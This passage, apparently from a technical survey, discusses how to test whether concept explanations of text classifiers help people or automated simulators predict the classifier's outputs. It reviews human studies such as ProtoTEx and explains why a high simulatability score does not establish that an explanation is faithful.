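*ProtoTEx* (2022) reports a test with a more balanced set of texts. The classifier detects propaganda in news sentences, and it was wrong about half of the 20 sentences in the test. People saw either the five training examples that best represented its evidence or five random ones. They predicted the classifier's decision correctly 50% of the time with the chosen examples and 43.3% with the random ones.

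Most of that gap seems to come from people's willingness to answer. They said they couldn't make a prediction in 8% of cases with the chosen examples and 23.3% with the random ones. When they did make a prediction, they were right about 54% of the time with the chosen examples and 56% with the random ones.

This matters because an explanation can lead people to share a classifier's mistakes instead of spotting them. In the same study, when people had to judge for themselves whether a sentence was propaganda, they were right 59% of the time without help. They were right only 38% of the time when shown explanations from cases where the classifier was wrong, and 26% when they also saw its prediction.

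Some human studies don't test whether concepts help people predict the classifier. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, four people read news stories with the classifier's predictions and picked up to three words that they thought had caused each prediction. On average, HI-Concept scored these words about twice as high as ConceptSHAP did. But the participants didn't have to predict any outputs, and they saw no concepts when they chose the words. The result shows that HI-Concept's explanations agree with people's intuitions, which is closer to plausibility than to simulatability.

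A larger study could combine the strengths of these designs, but to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 70%, it would need roughly 1,400 independent answers with explanations and as many without. Automated simulators are attractive mainly because they can produce that many answers.

Some evidence suggests that automated simulators can rank explanations as people do. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to repeat Hase and Bansal's forward test on income records. The program ranked LIME first, Anchors (another method) second and no explanation last, as people did. However, its scores were much higher. With LIME, it scored 94% to 100%, depending on how many examples it learned from, compared with 82% for people. The program also received the explanation of each record it had to predict, and LIME's explanations nearly reveal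 the answer. Agreement on the order of three conditions is encouraging, but it isn't enough to justify replacing people in tests of concepts.

### What a high score shows

A high score shows that the explanation, together with whatever the simulator already knew, was enough to predict the classifier's output on texts like those in the test. Subtracting the simulator's score without the explanation gives a better idea of what the explanation added, but even a large improvement doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

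Suppose somebody explains the five-excerpt classifier by saying that it marks films down for being funny. This explanation is false, because humour has no effect on the head. But a reader who believed it would predict "favourable" for E1 and E2 and "unfavourable" for E3 and E4, and get a perfect score on the balanced test. The reader would be wrong only about "A decent cast and decent jokes" (E5), which the classifier labels favourable. If few reviews praise both the acting and the jokes, even a much larger test might not expose the mistake.

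Counterfactual simulation would be more likely to expose the false explanation. We could ask a reader how the output changes when "The acting is superb" becomes "The acting is superb and I laughed all the way through". The false explanation implies that the output should fall, but the activation changes from (4, 0, 2) to (4, 4, 4) and the output stays at 4. This test resembles editing texts to test a label, except that a reader makes the prediction, so it also shows whether the explanation is clear enough to use.

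A faithful explanation can also score poorly. In *ConSim*, SVD ranked below the condition with no explanation, even though its rebuilding error was minimal and its importance scores were exact. This is probably because its concepts mix several ideas and are hard to put into words. A simulator may also fail to use a good explanation, as the results on IMDB suggest, or may already predict the classifier so well that an explanation can add little.

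Poché and colleagues found that simulatability tended to be higher for methods that scored well on measures of faithfulness, and lower for methods with more complex explanations. They suggest that simulatability reflects a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. But the faithfulness measures they used, such as completeness and the error in the rebuilt activations, apply to a whole set of concepts at once, so the correlation is little help in deciding whether the classifier uses a particular concept.

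The test is most useful alongside an intervention on the same concepts. If removing a concept changes many predictions but seeing it doesn't help anyone predict them, the concept's description probably needs work. If a concept helps people predict the classifier but removing it doesn't change the output, it probably stands in for something else the classifier uses, as humour did for the absence of praise for the acting.
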